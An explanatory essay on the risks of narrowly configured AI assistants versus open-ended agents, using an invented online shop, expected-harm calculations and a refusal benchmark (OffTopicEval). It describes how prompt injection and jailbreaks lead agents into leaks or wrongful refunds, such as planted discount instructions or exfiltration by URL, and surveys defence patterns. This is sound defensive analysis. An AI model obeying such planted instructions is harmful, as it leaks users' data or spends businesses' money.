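# The risks of narrow configured AI assistants compared with open-ended agents

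## What the two kinds of system are, and what to record about each

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on so much material that a single one can answer questions, write software, translate a contract and plan a trip. A *base model* is such a general-purpose model before anyone has set it up for a particular job. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had no training in following instructions.)

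People usually use a base model through a product that adds a *configuration*: the instructions, reference files, tools, permissions, memory and approval rules that somebody has chosen. The same model can run a chat window that answers questions about a shop's delivery times and an agent that browses the web, writes code and sends messages for hours without asking anyone. Both products have the model's knowledge and flaws, but they differ in what actions they can take and how much they do before a person checks. Anyone assessing the risk of either product therefore has to examine its configuration as well as the model.

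### How a base model becomes a product

The easiest thing to add is a *system prompt*, a developer's instructions to the model, which software places before the user's first message in every conversation. A developer might use it to instruct the model to act as an online shop's help assistant and discuss only orders and delivery. The prompt doesn't change the underlying model, which can in principle still do whatever it could do before.

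Next, the developer uploads reference files, such as a returns policy or a product catalogue. The software either pastes the whole file into the model's input or searches it for passages that match the question and pastes in only those.

A *tool* is a function the model can call to read data, compute something or change something outside the conversation. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the form its inputs must take. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request instead of an answer. Ordinary software around the model then reads the request, checks whether the rules allow it, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input.

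Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The model writes a request for the order-lookup tool that includes the order number. The software queries the shop's database and adds the result to the model's input, which now shows that the parcel left on Wednesday and the carrier reports a delay. The model then runs again and writes a reply. It could instead have requested another tool, looked at that result and requested a third. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer, the software reaches a limit on steps, or a rule makes it wait for a person. An agent that works through the night runs the same loop for many more rounds.

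The model receives everything in the loop as text in one input, including the system prompt, the customer's message, the passage from the returns policy and the database's reply. Developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a web page, but this learned behavior can fail. Attackers exploit this in two ways. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a message so that the model does something its developers trained or told it to refuse. In *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The user may have no part in a prompt injection attack.

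During a conversation, the model's input contains what both sides have written so far. After the conversation ends, that text is lost unless a program saves notes and adds some of them to later inputs. This long-term memory lets an agent work on a project for weeks, but it also means that false information or a planted instruction can carry over into later conversations.

Approval rules determine which tool calls need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement of a product for teams, lists editing a spreadsheet, sending an email and adding a calendar event as steps for which a builder can require permission. Two teams may therefore build the same agent with the same tools but require permission for different steps.

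### Custom GPTs, and what is replacing them

OpenAI's custom GPTs, which the company launched in November 2023, put most of these pieces into a form that people could assemble without programming. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, divide a custom GPT into five parts:

- Instructions set its role, tone and restrictions. They do the work of a system prompt.
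- Knowledge is the set of files the builder uploads.
- Conversation starters are ready-made opening questions. They help a newcomer and add nothing to what the system can do.
- Capabilities are tools that OpenAI supplies and the builder switches on: web search, image generation, a canvas for editing text and code, and a code interpreter that runs Python.
- Actions connect the GPT to outside services and databases. The builder supplies a schema, which describes the calls the service accepts, and a method of logging in.

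A GPT with only the first three parts can only produce text. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that when the code interpreter is on, users can download the knowledge files, so a builder who uploaded an internal price list has given every user access to it. With an action, the GPT may be able to alter records in a database.

OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* adds a sixth element, apps, which connect a GPT to services through the user's own accounts. A GPT can use apps or actions, but not both. GPTs have no saved memory, so each conversation starts fresh. Depending on the set-up, ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a request before it goes to an outside service. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. A GPT may therefore run on a different model from the one it was tested on, even if its builder has changed nothing.

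The two best-known products of this kind are being retired in late 2026. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, or in February 2027 for some workspaces, and is encouraging builders to use plugins instead. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire* that Gems, Google's equivalent, became read-only on personal accounts on 17 November and will be removed from them on 17 December. Business accounts keep Gems until at least March 2027. Google is replacing Gems with skills, which Tokuno (2026) describes in *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* as reusable custom instructions.

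OpenAI's developer guide *Plugin architecture* explains how the new products fit together. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions (when to use a workflow, which steps to follow, what a good result looks like) and, where needed, scripts, templates and reference files. A plugin packages skills, an MCP server, or both. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. It defines which tools exist, what inputs they take and who may use them. Instructions and knowledge files from an old GPT can move into a plugin mostly unchanged, but custom actions do not transfer. Digital Matters' migration guide *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) warns that rebuilding them requires a developer and probably an MCP server.

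The change in structure matters more for judging risk than the change of name. A custom GPT ran in its own conversation with a short list of tools, whereas a skill is added to a general assistant that may already have many. OpenAI advises developers to ship a skill alone when instructions and the model's existing tools are enough, so a skill for meeting notes can run in a session that also has access to email. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request, and some plugins can start work in response to an event, such as a change to a document. Siddiqui reports that Gemini users can combine several skills in one chat.

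*Codex Tool Reference* (2026) shows how many tools and skills such a session can include. It inventories one working session on 31 August 2026 in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and lists 232 tool interfaces and 44 skills. Eighty-nine of the interfaces are for the code-hosting site GitHub, 21 are for Gmail, and six are for using and coordinating sub-agents, or helper agents. An assessor who read only one of the 44 skills would have a very poor idea of what the session could do. Google's skills are more restricted for now, because several of Gemini's built-in tools, including Deep Research, do not yet work inside them.

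OpenAI does not offer GPTs for embedding in outside websites. If a shop wants an assistant on its own site, OpenAI directs its developers to the API, which lets their own software call the model. The developer then writes the system prompt, supplies the tools and runs the loop, and so decides almost everything an assessor would want to know.

### Three properties behind the word "narrow"

A *configured assistant* is a base model set up for one stated task, with few or no tools and a person directing each step. An *open-ended agent* is a base model that pursues broad goals over many steps, with general tools and little or no human approval. These are the ends of a range, and many products fall between them. For example, OpenAI describes a workspace agent that pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with a team. Its task is narrow, like a configured assistant's,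 but nobody directs the steps.

Cases like this are hard to classify because "narrow" covers several properties that can vary separately. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools, distinguishes three of them.

A system's *action space* is the set of things it can do in the world, as determined by its tools and permissions. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user has supplied login details, or through code execution if the user has supplied access tokens. Removing the Drive tool while leaving the other two routes in place does not remove ChatGPT's access to the Drive.

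*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends on how the system is set up, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop for permission or complete many steps from a single prompt, depending on its settings, and one mode skips permissions altogether.

*Goal complexity* is how far a system can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into steps and adapting the plan over a long period. It depends on how well the model chooses steps, how much text it can take in at once, and how well the memory software makes up for that limit. Stein contrasts customer-service agents on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests and keep no context from earlier ones, with research agents on early-2026 models, which make steady progress through long projects. A change of base model can therefore raise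 goal complexity even when the configuration stays the same, which is another reason to pay attention to the automatic model switches that OpenAI describes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can widen or restrict. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

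### Sorting the tools

Stein sorts tools by what they do and how constrained their environment is. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, and action tools change something outside the conversation. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, for instance through one company's interface, while a general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web or a whole computer.

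| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

In Stein's rating, general-purpose action tools widen the action space most, narrow-purpose action tools widen it somewhat, and the rest widen it less. This ordering ranks tools by breadth rather than harm. The Coinbase tool does one thing, but a mistaken transfer can cause immediate and irreversible loss. Stein therefore measures stakes separately, using O\*NET, a database of occupations that rates the impact of decisions in each one from 0 to 100. A tool takes the rating of the occupation it supports, with below 50 counted as low stakes and above 75 as high. This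 works well when a program has to sort 177,000 tools, but it is too coarse for judging a single product, where an assessor can ask how much harm the worst possible call to each tool would do.

Some tools also fit more than one column. A browser, for example, can both read pages and submit forms. It is safer to record it under action, its most powerful capability.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role. They keep the model, tools and environment constant and consider the same request at increasing levels of autonomy. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

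1. As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user wants it to.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
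4. As an *approver*, the user's part shrinks to giving or withholding consent.
5. As an *observer*, the user watches.

Only the user's role changes from level to level, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of a more capable model. That seems right, and it means an assessor can ask a developer why a product sits at level 4 rather than level 2.

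It helps to record who approves each kind of action, as well as the system's level on the scale, because the user's approval may not protect the business. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI system. When an agent starts helper agents, "the user approves" may therefore mean that one program approves another. In a shop, the user is normally the customer, who would approve their own refund, so the approval that protects the shop has to come from its staff.

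### Limits in words and limits in software

A shop can limit the refunds its assistant makes in two ways. It can write in the system prompt that the model must never refund more than $50, or it can program the payment system to reject any refund above $50. The first is an *instructed limit*, which works only if the model obeys it. The second is an *enforced limit*, which holds whatever the model does.

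The two kinds of system may look identical to ordinary customers. In one version of the order lookup, the tool accepts any order number, and the system prompt tells the model to look up only the customer's own orders. In another, the server takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that person's orders, whatever number the model sends. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the model sent the worst request the tool's format allows. If the only protection is that the model wouldn't send such a request, the limit is an instructed one.

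Most products contain both written and enforced limits. The instructions in a GPT or a skill can set boundaries in words. OpenAI's plugins are also subject to enforced limits. Installing a plugin cannot bypass the permissions set by a workspace or an outside service, and a plugin cannot use a connected app to reach content that the connection has no permission to access.

Enforced limits can also fail, but in different ways. Someone may set them too loosely or turn them off, as Claude Code's permission-skipping mode allows. The software may have a bug, or the limit may cover one route and leave another open, as with the Drive tool. When a second model screens the first one's requests, software blocks whatever the second model flags, but the flagging still depends on a model's judgement. It is therefore safer to record such a screen as a way to reduce failures than as an enforced limit.

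### One shop, four configurations

An invented online shop makes all this easier to compare. It uses one base model in four configurations.

Configuration A is a chat window on the website. The system prompt restricts it to questions about the shop, and software pastes in passages from the public help pages. The model has no tools, and the system keeps nothing once the conversation ends.

Configuration B serves logged-in customers and adds an order lookup. The server returns only the customer's own orders and accepts no changes to them. The order details stay in the model's input until the session ends.

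Configuration C can also issue refunds and send emails. The payment system rejects refunds above $50 per order. The system prompt includes an instruction to email only the customer, but the email tool accepts any address. Staff can follow conversations on a screen and step in, but the system doesn't wait for them before sending emails or issuing refunds within the limit.

Configuration D is an operations agent. The owner gives it broad goals, such as keeping the shop stocked and dealing with suppliers. It has a browser, code execution, email, long-term memory, logins to the shop's accounts and the ability to start helper agents. It can take any step without approval.

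A is a configured assistant and D is an open-ended agent. B is close to A. C is harder to classify, because the shop would probably call both B and C its "customer service assistant", but only C can spend money.

### The facts to record

A useful record consists of facts that someone else could check, best taken from the tool list, the permission settings and the code that runs the loop rather than from a product description. It should include the date and the version of the base model, because the model or the material it reads can change later. For example, files that a Gemini skill draws from Google Drive update in real time, so anyone with editing rights can alter what the assistant reads after the assessment. The table therefore covers both what text reaches the model and who can write it.

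| Fact to record | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Answer questions from the help pages | The same, plus order status | The same, plus refunds and emails | Run the shop's daily operations |
| Who gives it work | Any visitor | A logged-in customer | A logged-in customer | The owner, in broad terms |
| Base model | Shared by all four | Shared by all four | Shared by all four | Shared by all four, and by the helper agents |
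| Text it reads, and who can write it | Visitors' messages; help pages, which staff edit | As A, plus order records, including notes customers typed | As B | Any web page, any incoming email, its own notes, helpers' reports |
| Tools, in Stein's terms | None | One narrow perception tool | As B, plus two narrow action tools | General-purpose perception and action tools |
| Data within reach | Public pages | One customer's orders | One customer's orders | Whatever the shop's accounts hold |
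| Memory | None after the conversation | The session | The session | Long-term |
| Autonomy | Level 1: the visitor directs each step | Level 1: the customer directs each step | No single level: the customer directs the conversation, while staff can interrupt refunds and emails but need not approve them | Level 5: the owner can watch |
| Goal complexity | One question at a time | One question, perhaps two or three steps | One complaint from start to finish | Open goals over weeks, shared among helpers |
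| Instructed limits | Shop topics only | Shop topics only | Shop topics only; email only the customer | The owner's written goals and rules |
| Enforced limits | No tools to call | Own orders only; no changes to them | Own orders only; $50 refund cap | Only the permissions on its accounts |
| Hard to undo | Advice a visitor has acted on | The same, plus order details shown to the wrong person | The same, plus sent emails and paid refunds | Sent emails, purchases, deleted files, public posts |
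| Who can stop it | Staff, by switching off the chat | Staff, by switching off the chat | Staff, in the middle of a conversation | The owner, on noticing a problem |

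## Why a narrow configuration is usually judged lower-risk

Most people would rank A as the least risky of the shop's four configurations and D as the riskiest. Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, a software company that sells agents, gave similar advice in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* (around the start of 2025). He recommended agents for "menial and repetitive tasks" that people can define very clearly, but was hesitant about using them in legal sentencing. His advice implies that the task should be well defined and that little should depend on it. The usual argument for narrow configurations supports the first condition much better than the second.

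### Expected harm as a sum

The argument is easiest to check as a sum. List every action the system can reach, including sending text to the user. For each action *a*, estimate *p(a)*, the chance that the system takes it wrongly in a given conversation, and *s(a)*, the harm that one such mistake does. Then add up the products:

Expected harm per conversation = Σ *p(a)* × *s(a)*

An action can be wrong because the model made a mistake, a user tricked it or an attacker planted an instruction. Stein similarly distinguishes the base model, which determines how prone a system is to misbehave, from the tools, which determine whether misbehavior becomes harmful action.

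An enforced limit removes terms from the sum, while an instructed limit only lowers some of the probabilities. The table shows the calculation for configurations B and C, using invented figures.

| Wrong action | Times per 10,000 conversations | Harm each time | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that the customer acts on | 10 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| Order details shown to someone else using the customer's login | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
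| Refund that the shop doesn't owe, within the $50 cap | 20 | $40 | not possible | $800 |
| Email with order details sent to a stranger | 2 | $500 | not possible | $1,000 |
| Total | | | $500 | $2,300 |

C does more than four times as much expected harm as B, although both run on the same model.

If the payment system had no cap and C wrongly refunded a $1,500 order twice in 10,000 conversations, those refunds would add $3,000, more than all the other rows together. The enforced cap removes this row. If the shop instead wrote the cap into the system prompt and the model obeyed it 95% of the time, the row would shrink to $150.

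That figure depends on the 95%, which in turn depends on who is talking to the assistant. If a customer finds a wording that defeats the instruction and posts it online, and 50 conversations in 10,000 then use it, the figure in that row rises to $75,000, whereas with the enforced cap it stays at zero. Tests of the instruction can only estimate how well it holds against the wordings the testers tried.

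The developer could easily lower C's total to $1,300 by restricting its email tool to the address on the customer's account, which would eliminate the $1,000 email row.

Actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so some rows of the table should be sequences of actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that knows a user's account number and summarises emails. If it can read the inbox but not fetch web pages, an instruction planted in an email can't make it send the number out, and if it can fetch pages but not read the inbox, it never sees the instruction. With both tools, it can leak the number by fetching an attacker's web address that includes the number. C has three tools and so three pairs to check, whereas the Codex session with 232 tool interfaces has 26,796. Most of those pairs are surely harmless, but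 an assessor has to check them to know which.

### Reasons to expect fewer mistakes

People also argue that harm should be less likely in a narrow system, partly because developers can test a narrow task more fully. A shop could collect a few hundred real questions about deliveries and returns and check every answer, but nobody could write a similar list for "run the shop's daily operations".

A tester would want to try each branch in an agent's plan, meaning each point where the next step depends on what the agent finds, and an open-ended agent can have many more of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) compared plans that models wrote in advance for two kinds of agent. Plans for agents with a fixed set of well-defined tools averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for agents that operate a whole computer through its screen averaged 41.1 calls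 and 39.7 branches. The researchers had deliberately asked for many fallbacks in the second case, but even their simpler version had 19.8 calls and 11.3 branches.

A narrow assistant probably also tends to read less hostile text, since A reads help pages while D reads web pages and incoming email. Stein notes that agents are more likely to meet planted instructions on the open web. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request left the choice of action open than when it was fully specified. A and B are still exposed to attacks from their own customers, who can type whatever they like.

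A narrow configuration is also judged lower-risk because mistakes on a familiar task are easier to notice, and because a person usually decides whether to act on the assistant's answer. If the assistant says a parcel is still in the warehouse, a customer who can see it on the doorstep will ignore the answer. But this safeguard works only when the person can check the answer independently, and people who ask for help often cannot.

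### Six ways to trade generality for security

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest technical case for narrowness. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Better training and attack detectors help, but nobody can show that they will stop the next attack. The researchers therefore ask what a less general agent could guarantee. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

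They describe six design patterns that follow this rule to different degrees, and apply them to ten products. One is a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders, much like configuration C. They consider the retailer's own documents a small risk, because staff write them and the company could probably trace anyone who planted an instruction. This assumes that the chatbot doesn't read product reviews. The larger risk is the customer's message, which may be malicious or contain text an attacker tricked the customer into pasting. They recommend two of the patterns for this product.

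In the *action-selector* pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer can phrase a request in any way, and the software runs the closest match, such as sending a link to the latest order. At worst, a malicious message can make the model choose the wrong action from a list of safe ones. The pattern severely limits the assistant, which can't discuss what a lookup returned and turns away any reasonable request that the developers didn't foresee.

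*Context minimisation* removes the customer's message from the model's context once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a sofa and adds an instruction to offer a 90% discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from only the query and the database result, so the instruction is no longer there to follow. The reply also can't take account of anything else the customer mentioned, such as a narrow staircase, unless the query included it.

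The other four patterns are more useful when an assistant reads material from outsiders. In *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any such material. If a customer asks C to email an order's status, the plan is to look up the order and then send the email. An instruction hidden in the order record could change the wording of the email, but couldn't add a refund. But C also can't decide to issue a refund if the lookup shows that the parcel is lost. The pattern also doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer, because the plan is based on the customer's request.

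*Map-reduce* gives each untrusted document to a separate model, which may only return something simple, such as a yes or no. Another step combines the answers. To summarise reviews of a toaster, a shop could have a separate model mark each review for "good price" and "easy to use". An instruction planted in one review could affect only that review's marks. The shop has to choose the categories in advance, and the summary omits anything that doesn't fit them, such as a report that the toaster caught fire.

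The *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If a supplier's email contains a new contact address, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model can then have the software send a message to the placeholder without seeing the address. So if an instruction planted in the email makes the quarantined model extract the wrong address, the privileged model can't detect that it looks odd.

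*Code-then-execute* extends this idea by having the model write a complete program, which the software then runs. The program calls tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models. It can handle more complicated tasks than a list of steps can, but the model has to cover every situation that matters in advance. As with a fixed plan, planted text can still alter the content of a message that the program sends.

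Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since none is likely to suffice everywhere. They also recommend asking users to confirm sensitive actions, but they don't rely on confirmation, because tired users approve actions they shouldn't and an attacker can hide stolen data in an email as invisible characters.

### What the patterns guarantee

Dongol has since given machine-checked proofs of part of this case, for agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. The proofs compare each agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from that version. Suppose a user has told an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Using a planted instruction to get the calendar doesn't count as a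 leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked too, but using one to get a password reset code does.

The main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if software withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, does so no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. This holds for every plan, assuming that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that the model doesn't use secrets or refusals to decide when to obey, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools slightly later isn't enough, because the model may act on the instruction before they are withdrawn.

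Dongol also shows that the plain dual LLM design can leak. If the quarantined model has access to the user's private notes, a planted instruction can make it copy them into an answer that the plan then sends out. Software can prevent this by labeling private data and blocking its release, but in Dongol's example it also blocks the legitimate reply.

These proofs cover only leaks, not cases where an attacker makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything, such as issuing a wrongful refund. They also assume the user is trusted, which a shop can't assume of its customers. If C's designers counted the customer's first message as untrusted and applied the theorem's rule, C would lose its refund and email tools at the start of every conversation and become B. The proofs don't cover agents like D, whose model chooses each call as it goes, because these agents have no fixed plan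 to compare with. Such agents may still be secure, but they lack this guarantee.

### What the patterns cost

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete open-ended tasks. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and tested them with 560 combinations of task and attack. In every task, the agent has to change its plan after seeing something new and follow a harmless instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. They tested CaMeL, a well-known system that follows the code-then-execute pattern, with four models. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

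A score of zero is to be expected when every task requires something the design forbids. Real work mixes tasks that need replanning with tasks that don't, so the proportion matters. In AgentDojo, an older and widely used set of tests, Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of 97 that need it. It is less clear how much usefulness strict designs lose on those tests. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL and another strict design stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent, whereas Li and colleagues describe CaMeL's usefulness on the same tests as high. A shop would do better to count how many of its own customers' requests need a change of plan.

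Foerster and colleagues show that strict separation can work even for an agent that operates a computer. Their agent writes its whole plan, including fallbacks, before it sees the screen, so planted text can't add a step. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan tells it to click.

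*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that fixed plans are right for general-purpose agents, since something as ordinary as a missing software component can break them. It proposes that agents replan as they work, while a second model judges whether each change is suspicious. That model would see only a short, structured description of the change, so that an attacker has little room to manipulate it. People would settle ambiguous cases. The proposal seems sensible, but it lets untrusted text influence what the agent does, and it replaces a guarantee with a judgement that may be wrong. The same is true of *Twin Agent* (2026), in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to another that acts. This design greatly reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness, but it offers no formal guarantee.

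Models have also become much harder to fool since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when additional safeguards were on, and 3.7% succeeded without them. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried 6,000 times, without success, to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on the older Claude Opus 4.6.

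These very good results make the difference between narrow and open-ended systems smaller than it was in 2025. Attacks are less likely to succeed, but the harms they could cause are still possible. Even if the 6,000 attempts were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 2,000. For an action that could lose $100,000, that rate means an expected loss of $50 per attempt, and a determined attacker can make many attempts. Willison still advises against deployments in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

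### Harm that needs no tools

Every configuration can send text to a person, so no enforced limit on tools removes the risk from that text. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how such text can cause a loss. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought the flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

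The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The case shows what can happen when a customer believes a wrong answer, whatever software produced it. It can't be used to estimate how often language models make mistakes, because Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it was.

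The two reasons that depend on people did not protect the customer here. The mistake was hard to notice, even though the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The customer acted on the answer and was harmed by it. Configuration A could make the same mistake about the shop's returns policy and repeat it to everyone who asked, so one wrong sentence in a help page might cost far more than a single customer's claim.

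Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are a much more serious example. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that his attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established whether the chatbot had caused the death. Other families have brought similar suits, and the harm they allege requires no capability beyond conversation.

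A companion chatbot with no tools would look much like configuration A in a record of tools and autonomy. It has no dangerous functions to call, and the user directs every step. But its task isn't narrow. The conversation can be about anything and continue for months, which makes the chatbot very hard to test, and the user may be young, lonely or ill. An assessor who recorded only what the system could do outside the conversation would miss most of its risk.

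### Narrow tasks with high stakes

Mistakes in a well-defined task can also be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. Its sources are trustworthy and it changes nothing outside the conversation, but it would be a serious error to tell a patient that a drug won't cause nausea when the leaflet says it might. They suggest having the model find the relevant passages and showing the patient only those, so that the patient reads nothing that isn't in the leaflet. The model could still leave out a passage, such as a warning about who shouldn't take the drug.

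As an invented example, suppose one in 100,000 conversations with a medicine chatbot leads to an injury that we value at $500,000. The expected harm is then $50,000 per 10,000 conversations, more than 20 times the total for configuration C, which can spend money and send emails. The medicine chatbot's total is higher because each harmful mistake is much worse, even though it makes far fewer of them.

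A system that only recommends whether to approve a loan has two possible outputs, and a developer can test it on thousands of past applications. But if it is biased against some group of applicants, it may wrongly recommend refusing many of them, and none of them will see the decisions made about the others. Laws often treat such purposes as high-risk for this reason, even when the system has few tools.

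The argument for narrow configurations applies to versions of the same product. If the model, users and subject stay the same, an enforced limit that blocks an action also prevents the harm that action could do. It doesn't follow that a narrow assistant in medicine is safer than a broader one in a shop, or that a limit in the system prompt is as effective as one in the payment system.

Even within one product, removing a tool can make another mistake more likely. Configuration A has no order lookup, but customers will ask it about their parcels anyway. If it guesses, and 30 customers in every 10,000 conversations act on a wrong answer at a cost of $40 each, the total is $1,200, compared with $500 for B. The shop could instruct A to send such questions to its staff, but that is an instructed limit. In this case, a lookup that shows customers only their own orders may well make the assistant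 safer.

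## Testing whether instructions keep a model to its task

Configuration A's system prompt restricts it to questions about the shop. This is an instructed limit, and a developer can measure how well it holds by asking the assistant three kinds of question:

- In-scope questions, such as how to return a pair of shoes, which the assistant should answer.
- Plainly out-of-scope questions, such as one from a chemistry exam, which it should refuse.
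- Disguised questions, which ask for the same out-of-scope information but look like shop business. It should refuse these too.

The developer then calculates the share of in-scope questions the assistant accepted and the share of out-of-scope questions it refused. Both figures matter because an assistant that refused everything would never leave its task but would be useless to customers. Even if the assistant handles all 30 disguised questions correctly, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, so a few hundred questions are better.

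### Twenty-one assistants on 26 models

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for a bank, medical appointment scheduling and a human resources department. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it should do and what it must refuse. It also contained rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to out-of-scope questions and some examples. Many real system prompts are probably less thorough.

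The researchers tested these prompts on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked them. The plainly out-of-scope questions were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A Llama model made the disguised set by rewriting all of these questions separately for each assistant. A second model compared the versions and classified about 98.5% of the rewritten questions as asking for the same thing as the originals.

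The score combines acceptance and refusal. If *A* is the percentage of in-scope questions accepted and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates, then:

Score = 2 × *A* × *R* / (*A* + *R*)

GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 98.38% of the plainly out-of-scope questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones, so *R*, their average, is 80.87. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and *R*: 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04. A harmonic mean stays low if either figure is low, so an assistant that accepted every question would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

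The table shows the six closed models and four of the open-weight ones, tested in English. The number after each open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plainly out-of-scope refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
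| Mistral (24) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

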